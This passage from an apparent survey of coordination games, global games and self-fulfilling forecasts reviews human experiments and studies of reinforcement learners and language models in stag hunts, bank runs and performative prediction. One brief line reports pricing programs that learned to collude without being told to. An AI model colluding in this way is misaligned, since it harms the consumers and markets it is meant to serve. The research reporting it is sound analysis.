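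Pairs coordinate more easily than large groups, so the result may not carry over to a crowd of depositors. The result doesn't seem to depend on playing repeatedly with the same partner, because Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when they changed the pairs every round. They also tried several standard models of imperfect reasoning, including one based on the logit rule for mistakes, but none explained the whole pattern without strong assumptions. In a later experiment, *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), they found that people relied too heavily on their private information when the outcome depended on someone else, but not when they were deciding alone. People seem to have more trouble predicting the other player than handling noisy numbers.

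Other kinds of uncertainty may matter more than the private noise about payoffs that global games emphasise. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Ioannou and Makris (2019) found that uncertainty about the number of players influenced behaviour more than this noise did, and that behaviour was closer to the theory's predictions when the number of players was uncertain.

### The reply: public information may not be fully shared

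Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, responded to the finding that players use thresholds even with public information. They wrote that the payoffs in such experiments are only "ostensibly" common knowledge. Everyone may see the same number on a screen, but a player can still doubt whether the others have understood it, or whether they trust everyone else to have understood it. Morris and Shin read the players' caution as a sign of this doubt. In global games, a tiny amount of private uncertainty is enough to select an equilibrium, so the sessions with public information might be global games too.

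This reply risks protecting the theory from any result, because experimenters can never prove that players have no such doubts. But Morris and Shin also propose measuring the doubt by using a player's threshold to infer how likely that player thinks success is. In the second row of Heinemann and colleagues' table, players with public information attacked once the payoff from success reached about 52.6. Giving up a sure 50 for a chance of 52.6 makes sense only if success is at least 95% likely. Success required seven attackers, so players had to be that confident that at least six of the other 14 would attack. They doubted each other much less than the theory requires, since players who thought every number of other attackers equally likely, as in the global-game limit, would have put the chance at only 60%.

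An example that Morris and Shin take from the economist Lawrence Summers has the same feature. Investors have each lent $10 and will earn $1 if the borrower survives, which requires that no more than a third of them withdraw. Summers thought that staying was the more robust outcome. Under the global-game rule, however, the borrower has a one-in-three chance of survival, so staying has an expected loss of $6.33 and everyone should withdraw. Morris and Shin acknowledge the irony of this result, since they had quoted Summers to motivate the theory.

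Cary Frydman and Salvatore Nunnari have since turned the reply into a testable hypothesis. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Strategic Behavior* (2021), they suggest that people perceive even a clearly displayed payoff with a small error. Two people looking at the same number then have slightly different impressions of it, which makes the public game a global game. People with limited attention should perceive payoffs more precisely when the possible values lie in a narrow range, so their impressions should match more often. In the investment game at θ = 0.6, for example, two players who follow the global-game rule take the same action 73% of the time if their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and almost always if it is 0.01.

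Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested this by varying the range from which they drew the payoffs. Subjects coordinated more often when the range was narrower, which many other models of learning and imperfect reasoning do not predict. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to noisy perception. Their result is the best experimental support for the defenders so far, and it could explain why Heinemann and colleagues found thresholds in both kinds of session. It doesn't obviously explain Szkup and Trevino's results, where smaller errors moved players away from the risk-dominant threshold.

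### Experiments in which people forecast

In these games people chose actions, and their forecasts of each other were implicit. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) made forecasting the task. They divided 72 subjects into 12 groups of six. Each subject ran a firm and, in each of 50 periods, forecast the average employment at the other firms. The computer then used that forecast to choose how many workers the firm hired. Because firms were more productive when others employed more people, three forecasts could come true if everyone made them: 6.25, 12.54 and 16. Each firm's profit was 8 at the highest level and 3.125 at the lowest.

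At the start of each period, the screen showed a forecast of either low or high employment. The instructions explained that the computer generated these forecasts at random. Nine of the 12 groups still largely followed them, so a meaningless forecast came true because people expected it to. Six groups earned their firms' profits, and four of these followed the forecasts even though each low one cost them more than half their potential profit. The other six groups earned money only for predicting accurately, and five of them followed the forecasts, more closely than the profit groups did. The remaining three groups drifted towards a constant level, one high and two low.

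These results favour public signals and learning over payoff dominance. No group settled on 12.54, the fixed point that, like the 60% forecast in the bank example, is unstable under learning. But the experimenters had encouraged subjects to take the announcements seriously by secretly setting employment to match them in six practice periods, so subjects began with different expectations for the two announcements. Arifovic and colleagues report that results elsewhere are mixed. John Duffy and Eric Fisher found that people's response to random announcements depended on the wording and on how the market worked. In a two-action game that Julie Beugnot and colleagues studied, random signals disrupted coordination on the better equilibrium but never led players to settle on the worse one.

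Cars Hommes and his co-authors have run many experiments without announcements. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, subjects repeatedly predict a market price that depends on their predictions (Hommes 2011, in the survey *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*). They see past prices but not the equation that produces them, and they earn more when their errors are smaller.

In the asset-market version, a high forecast raises demand and therefore the price. Suppose a share pays a dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%. If traders on average expect a price of p next period, the share is worth (p + 3)/1.05 today. The only fixed point is 60, the fundamental price. But if everyone expects 70, the price is 69.5, so their forecasts look almost perfect. Because the slope of this map is about 0.95, just below 1, only one forecast is exactly accurate but many others are nearly accurate.

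Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, ran such markets with six forecasters each, plus a few computerised traders who expected the price to return to its fundamental value. Prices differed significantly from that value, and groups with the same instructions behaved differently. In some groups the price slowly converged to the fundamental value, in some it kept oscillating, and in others the oscillations gradually faded. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, reproduced all three patterns with one model, in which people switch towards whichever forecasting rule has recently been most accurate. If most forecasters start by following trends, the price continues the trend, so trend-following looks accurate and more people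 adopt it.

Bubbles can also form in larger groups, where one might expect individual errors to cancel out. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2016) ran markets of 21 to 32 people and saw several large bubbles in six of seven markets. The bubbles appeared faster than in smaller groups.

Asking people to forecast further ahead did help. In an experiment by Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), markets where everyone forecast over a short horizon often stayed far from the fundamental price for long periods. Long-horizon forecasts differed more between people, and this disagreement kept the group from settling on a wrong price. A modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough to bring the market back towards its fundamental price.

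## What language models and learning agents do in coordination games

Experimenters have more control over software players than over human subjects. They can run the same player hundreds of times, read its written reasoning, and pair it with an exact copy of itself. Explaining its choices is harder, because a program can choose the safe action without any reasoning about risk.

### Reinforcement learners

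A reinforcement learner tries out actions and gradually comes to favor those with higher payoffs. The classic experiments paired independent learners, each adjusting only to its own payoffs. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier found that as the penalty for miscoordination grew, such pairs reached the best joint outcome less often and settled on a safer one instead. In 2018, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer reported the same tendency in stag hunts.

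The investment game with θ = 0.4 shows why. If both learners begin by choosing at random, each sees its partner invest half the time, so investing loses 0.1 on average while staying out yields 0. Both therefore invest less, which further lowers the return from investing. They would learn to invest only if they began by investing more than 60% of the time. Starting from random play therefore leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium, although neither program reasons about risk.

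Peysakhovich and Lerer found that it can help to make just one of the two learners value its partner's payoff as well as its own. In the investment game, this learner gains from investing when its partner invests more than 30% of the time, so it learns to invest even when play starts out random. Once it invests more than 60% of the time, its selfish partner does better by investing too.

Learning programs don't always end up at the safe outcome. In work by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude without being told to (cited in Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*).

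### Stag hunts between language models

In the newer experiments, language models receive the rules and the history of play as text, and their weights do not change during the game. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two stag hunts. The models usually played ten rounds with the same partner.

| Both hunt | Hunting alone | Safe while the other hunts | Both safe | Size of hunting's basin |
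|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1/4 |

Playing safe is risk-dominant in both stag hunts, and the first has the same payoffs as the example adapted from Aumann. These games could show whether models follow payoff dominance or risk dominance, but the main results don't. Affonso reports that models matched their partners in 62% to 85% of rounds, and concludes that they coordinate about equally well. These rates pool the stag hunts with four other games, including one in which one player wins by not matching. They also count a round as a success whether both players hunt or both play safe.

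The models differed much more in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The nine strongest models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, so their individual figures are less precise than those of the 16 cheaper models.

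*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models hunted. It tested seven models in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. Players chose in turn and saw the choices announced before theirs. Hunters got 4 each if enough players hunted and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always paid 2. In the main setting, with five players and three hunters needed, the experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices. Counting the choices players made before any reversal, enough players hunted in 97% of rounds when one player's choices were reversed and in 78% when four players' choices were.

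Hunting is risk-dominant in Liu and colleagues' main setting, although they describe playing safe that way. A player who thinks each of the other four is equally likely to hunt or play safe has an 11/16 chance of finding at least two other hunters, so hunting is worth 2.75. Under the global-game rule, which treats every number of other hunters as equally likely, the chance is 3/5 and hunting is worth 2.4. Both values exceed the payoff of 2 from playing safe, so risk dominance and payoff dominance both favour hunting. If the group needed four hunters, these values would fall to 1.25 and 1.6, and the two criteria would conflict. The prompt also includes the game's name and a request to help the group reach the "best equilibrium", which comes close to telling players to hunt.

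The experiment gives better evidence on how models respond to each other. When three of the five players must hunt for the hunt to succeed, hunting is the better choice if each of the others hunts with a probability above about 39%. Across all settings, 83% of players' choices matched a threshold rule of this kind applied to the choices they had just seen. Six of the seven models generally hunted more often as the share of announced choices to hunt rose past the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, showed no clear threshold.

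### Bank runs between language models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in three financial games. A single model played every role in an episode, and each model played each version of a game five times.

In the bank-run game, 15 depositors hold 15 units in total and can withdraw in any of 12 rounds. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying until the end if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it must pay most withdrawals by selling assets for 0.85 that would later be worth 1.131. It fails once depositors have withdrawn about 57% of deposits, and those who stayed get at most 0.84 per unit. If depositors had to choose once and thought every level of withdrawals equally likely, they would do better to withdraw.

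In the debt game, eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. Two early repayments would use up almost all of the borrower's safety margin. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs 14 of 15 investors. A failed pledge costs an investor only the 3% interest per round on the money, compared with a 15% reward if the project goes ahead.

Fu and colleagues also tested three kinds of commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could pay players to commit. In the second, it could ask them to sign an unpaid agreement. In the third, the players could form their own coalition. The table shows the number of successful episodes out of 35.

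| Game | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Debt renewal | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Without commitments, the bank failed in 77% of episodes. It survived all five episodes when DeepSeek played the depositors, but failed every time with either GPT-5.6 model, Claude Sonnet 5 or GLM. Fu and colleagues say results were better in crowdfunding because hesitation does no lasting damage there, whereas each early withdrawal weakens the bank for everyone who stays.

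The bank may have been fragile partly because depositors reported a probability of withdrawing, which the software then used to draw their action at random. A depositor who reports only 7% every round has a 58% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds, and 15 such depositors would break the bank about half the time. A model that used a small number to express mild concern would therefore help cause a run. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average reported probability rose towards 53% as the runs developed. Fu and colleagues suggest asking depositors for a direct choice as a further check.

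Commitments helped largely because they kept deposits in the bank. If more than about 43% of deposits are locked in and the bank has promised no extra payments, it survives even if all the other depositors withdraw. Coalitions locked in 79% of deposits on average. Like Diamond and Dybvig's limit on withdrawals, the commitments removed the bad equilibrium instead of persuading depositors to expect the good one. Paid commitments worked less well in the bank and debt games because the promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed.

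Expectations may have improved too. Depositors who had not joined a coalition reported a withdrawal probability of about 20%, though they also had less to fear because others could not easily leave. Across the games, 82% of episodes succeeded when more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, compared with 37% when no more than 10% was. Early commitment may not have caused the success, since models that trust each other may both commit early and stay.

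### A reversed prediction

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated the crisis of March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank. An older, small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, played the depositors, who saw their bank's finances, the latest withdrawal rate and their neighbours' social media posts. In the main simulation, which lasted 50 rounds, Silicon Valley Bank lost 30% of its deposits and First Republic lost 40%, and both failed. A regional bank lost 6% and survived.

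Silicon Valley Bank's failure in the simulation was partly predetermined, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted its worsening finances and closed it once 25% of deposits had left. They found similar contagion when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, which suggests that the links between depositors mattered more than the model's reasoning.

They then compare the simulation with the theory of global games, but get the theory's prediction backwards. In their version, depositors withdraw if they see a signal of the bank's strength below 0.251. They put the bank's actual strength at 0.93 and the standard deviation of the errors at no more than 0.05. Almost no depositor would then see a signal below the threshold, and their formula gives a withdrawal rate of practically zero:

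Φ((0.251 − 0.93)/0.05) = Φ(−13.6).

Rajan and Ruaño nevertheless write that the theory predicts withdrawals of more than 99%. The threshold cannot be right either, because they also assume that withdrawing is dominant at any strength below 0.70. By their calculation, staying is dominant above 0.926, so nobody should withdraw at 0.93.

The mistake undermines their conclusion that language models' behavior falls between the predictions of the older theory, which has two equilibria, and those of global games. By their own figures, the 30% withdrawal rate is far above the global-games prediction. A correct comparison would need a new threshold calculated from the depositors' payoffs.

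### Reasoning, imitation or shared training

At least three things could explain how language models play these games. A model may work out the risk of each action from the payoffs. It may instead imitate the human writing in its training data, which includes textbook stag hunts and accounts of bank runs. Or models with similar training may share habits that lead them to the same choice without much reasoning about the game.

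Fu and colleagues' prompt encourages the models to imitate depositors, since it tells each one that it is "simulating the behavior" of a depositor. Their results also give some evidence that the models were not reasoning carefully about risk. In one variant, the bank had more cash and better assets, so it could survive losing about 77% of its deposits instead of 57%. Four models played this variant, and the bank survived in three of 20 episodes, compared with one of 20 before. Models weighing the risks should have responded more strongly, although the way they reported probabilities could have hidden some of the response.

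The clearest evidence of shared habits comes from games in which the payoffs don't favor any option. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders. Under one version of the instructions, players just chose an option. Under another they guessed a partner's choice, and under a third they tried to coordinate with a partner.

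When the instructions asked only for a choice, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and in the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. This suggests that much of the models' agreement came from shared tendencies, while people were better at finding an answer that others would also find obvious. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

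More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote long arguments and then picked the first option on the list, which is a poor focal point when the order is random. Prompting the models to pick the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above. The models evidently contained useful information about human culture but did not use it without such a prompt.

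Shared habits help players make matching choices, but they don't determine whether those choices lead to a good outcome. In Fu and colleagues' study, all the depositors were copies of one model, and most of the banks still failed. Similarity could favour the better outcome if a model reasons that its partner will probably make the same choice it does.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each decision. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

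Many models treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a theory in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the partner to make the same change with probability b. In the investment game, a player who switches from staying out to investing then expects a payoff of θ − 1 + b. With θ = 0.4, this is positive when b is above 0.6, so players who believe they are that similar will not both stay out. Joint investment is then the only equilibrium, although staying out is risk-dominant. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

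In stag hunts, the similarity score mainly affected choices when it was low. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when the researchers said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. A meaningless number can therefore work like a sunspot if enough players respond to it.

Experimenters can tell the explanations apart by changing one feature of a game at a time. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were the main cause.

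| Change | Reasoning about risk | Imitation of people | Shared habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the payoffs but keep the story | Choices switch when the risk-dominant action changes | Choices shift gradually, as in human experiments | Little change |
| Vary the story but keep the payoffs | No change | Choices follow the story | Choices may change, but similar models still match |
| Pair models from different families | Little change | Little change | Fewer matches |
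| Reward players for choosing differently | Choices spread out | Choices spread out about as much as people's do | Players still match |

Affonso labels the options with neutral letters, which helps remove the story, but a model may still recognize the game from its familiar payoffs. A better test would use unfamiliar payoffs and vary the size of the basin of attraction for hunting from well below 1/2 to well above it, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with people.

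*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses the last design in the table. It distinguishes primary monoculture, the similarity that models show regardless of incentives, from strategic monoculture, the similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. Games that reward different choices can separate the two, because a model that is only following a habit will keep matching its copies even when this lowers its payoff. In games that reward matching, shared habits and deliberate coordination both produce matches. The experiments also examine the models' stated reasoning, although a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice.

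For bank runs, a simple next step would be to mix models within one bank. If the DeepSeek depositors left their money in only because the other depositors were also DeepSeek, they should begin to withdraw once some of the others were GPT-5.6.

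## Whether the arguments for risk dominance reach a single forecaster

Players in a coordination game choose actions that affect one another's payoffs, whereas a forecaster rewarded by a scoring rule only chooses a number. Published work rarely connects the two. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that multi-agent extensions of performative prediction have covered multiple predictors, but not multiple people whose choices depend on one another. Much of the comparison therefore has to come from worked examples.

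### Which assumptions survive

In the investment game with many players, investing pays θ − 1 + l if a share l of the others invest. Suppose everyone knows θ, and a forecaster announces that a share p will invest, and everyone believes it. A strictly proper rule scores the forecaster on whether a randomly chosen player invests.

| Assumption behind risk dominance | Investors | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
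| Several people decide | Yes | No |
| Each is unsure what the others will do | Only if they doubt the forecast | No, though it may be unsure how readers will react |
| Each has a private signal of θ | Not if everyone knows θ | It has no peers whose signals could differ from its own |
| At extreme values of θ, one choice is best whatever happens | Yes | Yes |
| The payoff from a choice depends on θ | Yes | Only through the outcome |

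The last row matters most. Risk dominance compares what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium, and these losses depend on θ. The forecaster bears neither loss. Under the quadratic rule, it loses 1 at every θ if it announces 0 when everyone invests or 1 when nobody does.

Private signals select an equilibrium because players don't know how their signals rank among everyone else's. A lone forecaster doesn't face this uncertainty because there are no other players' signals to compare with its own. If it doesn't know how readers will react, it can average over their possible reactions, as Oesterheld and colleagues do, and treat the result as its forecast map.

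The dominance regions do have a counterpart for a single forecaster. If θ is above 1, everyone invests whatever the forecaster announces, so 1 is the only accurate forecast. If θ is below 0, the only accurate forecast is 0. In a global game these extremes determine what happens in between, because each player thinks about players with slightly different signals. But if a forecaster treats each θ as a separate problem, what would happen at 1.1 doesn't affect its forecast at 0.4.

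### Retraining and scoring in the investment game

For θ between 0 and 1, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate, and the boundary between their basins is at 1 − θ.

A forecaster that always announces the latest observed share reaches a self-fulfilling forecast after a single round. If its first forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the probability that everyone ends up investing is θ. The risk-dominant outcome is therefore more likely, but not certain. At θ = 0.4, for example, staying out is risk-dominant, but 40% of such forecasters end up at full investment.

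Whether a forecaster reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium depends on its starting forecast. It reaches full investment if it starts above 1 − θ, and full investment is risk-dominant if θ is above 1/2. A forecaster that starts at 1/2 therefore always reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, because 1/2 is above 1 − θ exactly when θ is above 1/2. Its readers make the same calculation as a player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. A forecaster that starts at 90%, perhaps because of data from a better project, reaches full investment whenever θ is above 0.1, even if staying out is risk-dominant.

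A forecaster that maximises a symmetric score is indifferent between announcing 0 and 1, since both earn a perfect score. An asymmetric rule can break the tie, but the result does not depend on θ. A forecaster that gets a bonus when people invest will announce 1 whether θ is 0.01 or 0.99.

Private costs of investing can break this tie. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the costs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Announcing 1 then leads 99.9% of players to invest, while announcing 0 leads 2.3% to invest. The quadratic score is about −0.001 for announcing 1 and −0.023 for announcing 0. More generally, if θ is above 1/2, costs are distributed symmetrically around zero and the scoring rule is symmetric, any forecast p below 1/2 scores worse than 1 − p. The forecaster then favours the risk-dominant outcome, because fewer players deviate from it.

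Other kinds of variation between players lead to different results. Suppose there are no private costs, but 3% of players always invest and 1% never do. Then 99% invest if the forecaster announces 1, and 3% invest if it announces 0. The forecaster prefers to announce 1 at every θ between about 0.03 and 0.99, including those where staying out is risk-dominant.

### Forecasts based on similar cases

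A forecaster that generalises from one θ to another has the link that a case-by-case forecaster lacks. *Contagion through learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008) studies players of the same investment game who face a different θ every period. The players see θ exactly but have never met that value before, so they estimate the payoff from investing by averaging the payoffs from past periods with similar values.

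Players eventually learn to invest at values of θ above 1, where investing is dominant. Investing then looks attractive at values just below 1 too, because the other player invested in some similar past cases. Investment spreads downwards from there, and staying out spreads upwards from 0. Steiner and Stewart proved that if players rely only on very similar cases, they almost surely end up with a single threshold, whatever they did at first. The threshold equals the share of weight that players give to cases with a lower θ than the current one. It is 1/2 if they weight lower and higher cases equally, and 0.3 if lower cases get 30% of the weight.

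Their theorem concerns players who estimate their own payoffs, but a similar process can operate through a forecaster. Suppose that in each round the forecaster observes projects at every θ from somewhat below 0 to somewhat above 1. Its next forecast for each project is the average share who invested in projects whose θ is within 0.1 of that project's. If everyone has been investing above some cutoff k, the forecast at k is 50%, which induces investment there only if k is above 1/2. The next cutoff is (k + 0.1)/1.2.

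| Rounds | Cutoff if people first invest only above θ = 1 | Cutoff if people first invest above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The forecaster reaches the risk-dominant threshold only because it averages over neighbouring projects, which makes it inaccurate near the threshold. Once the cutoff is at 1/2, it forecasts 75% for a project with θ = 0.55, although everyone invests. A more flexible model could learn exactly where investment begins and forecast 0 just below the cutoff and 1 just above it. Its forecasts would be more accurate, and the cutoff would stay wherever it started. Steiner and Stewart rule out such jumps in the forecast by assuming that similarity changes continuously with θ.

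In larger groups, this kind of learning can also select a different outcome from a global game. In a stag hunt that pays 1 if all ten hunters take part, players in a global game hunt only if the safe option pays less than 0.1. By Steiner and Stewart's formula, learners who weight cases equally would hunt if it paid less than 0.5. In the past cases they learn from near the threshold, either all the others hunted or none did, so they give no weight to the possibility that a hunt fails because one person stayed away.

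### Readers with private information

Global games could also apply to the forecaster's readers. Suppose each reader observes θ with a private error whose standard deviation is 0.01, while the forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the forecaster estimates θ at 0.6, it announces an expected share of about 70%. Readers who understand its method can recover the estimate from the announcement, so the forecast works as a public signal.

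This signal is so much less precise than the readers' own that Morris and Shin's elimination argument still leaves one equilibrium. Readers invest if their private signals are above about 0.49, close to the risk-dominant threshold. If the forecaster raised its announcement by one percentage point, expected investment would rise by only about 0.07 points, so just one forecast can be accurate. Readers know θ almost exactly, so nearly everyone or nearly no one will invest, and the 70% is an average of these two outcomes.

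The result depends on the forecaster knowing much less than its readers. There is a single equilibrium at every possible estimate only if the forecaster's error is above about 0.053, more than five times the readers' error. If the forecaster is better informed, several different forecasts can again be accurate. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) describes exceptions. Players who openly disagree enough about the payoffs have only one equilibrium, and a more precise public signal can sometimes remove equilibria.

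Besides revealing an estimate of θ, announcing a share may help readers coordinate. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) distinguishes two effects of signals about what other players are doing. The signals carry information about payoffs, which by itself would strengthen the case for one equilibrium, but they also help players coordinate, which can restore multiple equilibria. The comparison is only suggestive, because these signals are about what players do, whereas readers get a forecast before they act.

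Someone with a stake in the project can have a different effect. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), a leader irreversibly chooses whether to act, and followers then choose whether to act too. The followers may face several equilibria after the leader's move, but the game as a whole has only one equilibrium in which everyone uses a cutoff. The leader's decision to act conveys something about θ because the leader, unlike a forecaster rewarded only for its score, risks acting without enough support.

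Readers may also keep learning about θ while they respond to one another's past choices. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) models this situation without a forecaster and finds that players choose the risk-dominant action in the long run if and only if they learn slowly enough. The precision of their beliefs (the inverse of the variance) must grow more slowly than the square of time. If players receive one new private signal of constant quality each period, precision grows in proportion to time, which is slow enough.

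### Noise in training

Random noise in training might act like rare mistakes. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps based on random samples of the data. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the step size stays constant, the time this process spends near each possible resting point depends exponentially on an "energy", which is determined by the training objective and the noise. The process spends most of its time near the point with the lowest energy, which isn't always the one with the lowest loss.

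Their theorem assumes a fixed objective, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast changes the data it learns from. We can still do a similar calculation for a single probability. On a graph, the forecast map meets the diagonal at its fixed points, where forecasts are accurate. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, how hard it is to leave a fixed point depends on the area between the map and the diagonal, from that point to the boundary of its basin.

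In the investment game, these areas are triangles. The triangle next to the forecast of 0 has area (1 − θ)²/2, and the one next to the forecast of 1 has area θ²/2. Suppose the forecaster moves a fraction η of the way to the latest observed share each round, and the observation has an error with standard deviation s. For small η, the long-run odds of everyone investing, as opposed to nobody, are approximately e raised to the power

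(2θ − 1)/(ηs²).

The odds favour investing when θ is above 1/2, as they do when players make mistakes under the logit rule. With θ = 0.6, η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the odds are a few thousand to one. Without noise, a random start gives odds of only three to two.

The long-run outcome therefore depends on how hard each fixed point is to leave, and the width of its basin can be a poor measure of that. In the bank-run map, the basin of the 10% forecast is one and a half times as wide as that of the 90% forecast, but the area to overcome in leaving it is almost four times as large.

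Two of the assumptions behind this calculation may fail. Azizian and colleagues require noise that never disappears. But in the investment game, once everybody or nobody invests, every sample of players shows the same investment rate, so sampling produces no noise. The forecaster then stays where it is unless errors enter in some other way.

The noise may also differ between states, an objection Bergin and Lipman raised to selecting equilibria by counting mistakes. If s is 0.5 when everyone invests but 0.25 when nobody does, the forecaster at θ = 0.6 forecasts 0 most of the time, even though investing is risk-dominant.

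### The oracle game

Dividing the forecaster into two players also brings back strategic uncertainty. In Treutlein and Hudson's oracle game, a predictor chooses p to maximise its score S(p, q), while a world model chooses q to be as close as possible to f(p). The two could be parts of one AI system. Treutlein and Hudson proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the Nash equilibria are exactly the fixed points of f. The game therefore explains why such a system would make an accurate forecast, but not which one.

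They suggest that the game could also describe a single forecaster that uses causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes. The forecaster would have to believe that its announcement is correlated with the chance of the event but does not cause it.

Harsanyi and Selten's formula doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose both players of the oracle game in the investment example can choose only 0 or 1. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor loses 1 by deviating from either equilibrium, and the world model loses 1/2 because Treutlein and Hudson set its payoff at minus half the squared error. The product of these losses is 1/2 at both equilibria, so the equilibria tie at every θ. A bonus for investment doesn't break the tie, because the predictor cannot change q by deviating alone.

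If the players can choose any number from 0 to 1, the outcome depends on who moves first. A predictor that moves first and assigns equal probability to q = 0 and q = 1 announces 1/2. The world model replies with 1 if θ is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, and the two then stay at the risk-dominant outcome. But if the world model moves first with q = 1, the predictor announces 1, and everyone invests even at θ = 0.1. If the predictor moves first and chooses its forecast by anticipating the world model's response, it faces the score-maximising problem again.

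### Several forecasters

With more than one forecaster, each must consider what the others will announce. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each forecaster accounts for its own influence on the data. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each takes the data as given. With a single forecaster, the first reduces to the optimal forecast and the second to the stable forecast. Their results on retraining require the forecasters' combined influence to be weak, which leaves only one stable equilibrium, so the problem of selecting among stable equilibria does not arise.

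The linear model in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) also has a unique stable point, but for a different reason. Higher predictions lower the outcome, as on the road that empties when drivers expect a jam. Forecasters who learn in small enough steps reach the stable point. If their combined influence is too large for the size of their steps, their forecasts can become chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting forecasts grow quickly.

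*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its main theorem to several forecasters without restricting their influence, but the theorem doesn't determine which stable mixture they reach.

In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a prediction market, every trader submits a probability at the same time, and the market announces the average, weighted by the traders' capital. The forecast map then determines the event's probability from this average, and a proper scoring rule rewards each trader. A trader with weight w has a fraction w of a lone forecaster's influence, and the upper bound on the trader's error shrinks by the same factor. Any equilibrium of the market is therefore close to a fixed point if every trader's weight is small.

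The market forecast can be close to any of the self-fulfilling forecasts. With 100 equal traders, the bank-run map and the quadratic rule, the market has equilibria at about 9.7%, 59.5% and 90.7%. In each, the market forecast is within 0.3 percentage points of the true chance of a run.

Treutlein and Hudson assume that all traders know the forecast map. If traders instead have private information about the payoffs, the global-game argument applies to them almost unchanged. Suppose investors know θ and believe the market forecast. There are very many small traders, and each sees θ with a private error of 0.1. Everyone invests when θ is above 1, so each trader announces at least the probability they assign to θ being above 1. At θ = 0.9, these minimum announcements average 24%, above the 10% needed for everyone to invest.

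The same reasoning shows that everyone will invest at any θ above 0.852. Each further step uses the same equation as Morris and Shin's elimination argument, so the cutoffs match those in the global-game table and converge to 1/2. The market forecast therefore leads to the risk-dominant outcome, even though no trader loses anything if an investor invests alone.

This extension of Morris and Shin's proof requires traders to submit forecasts without seeing the market's average. In most real markets they can see the price, which may reveal θ and restore multiple equilibria, as in Angeletos and Werning's model of asset prices.

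Traders must also be small. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model in which a manipulator can move the price even in the long run, although later trades partly reverse the change. In this model, markets with more traders are harder to manipulate.

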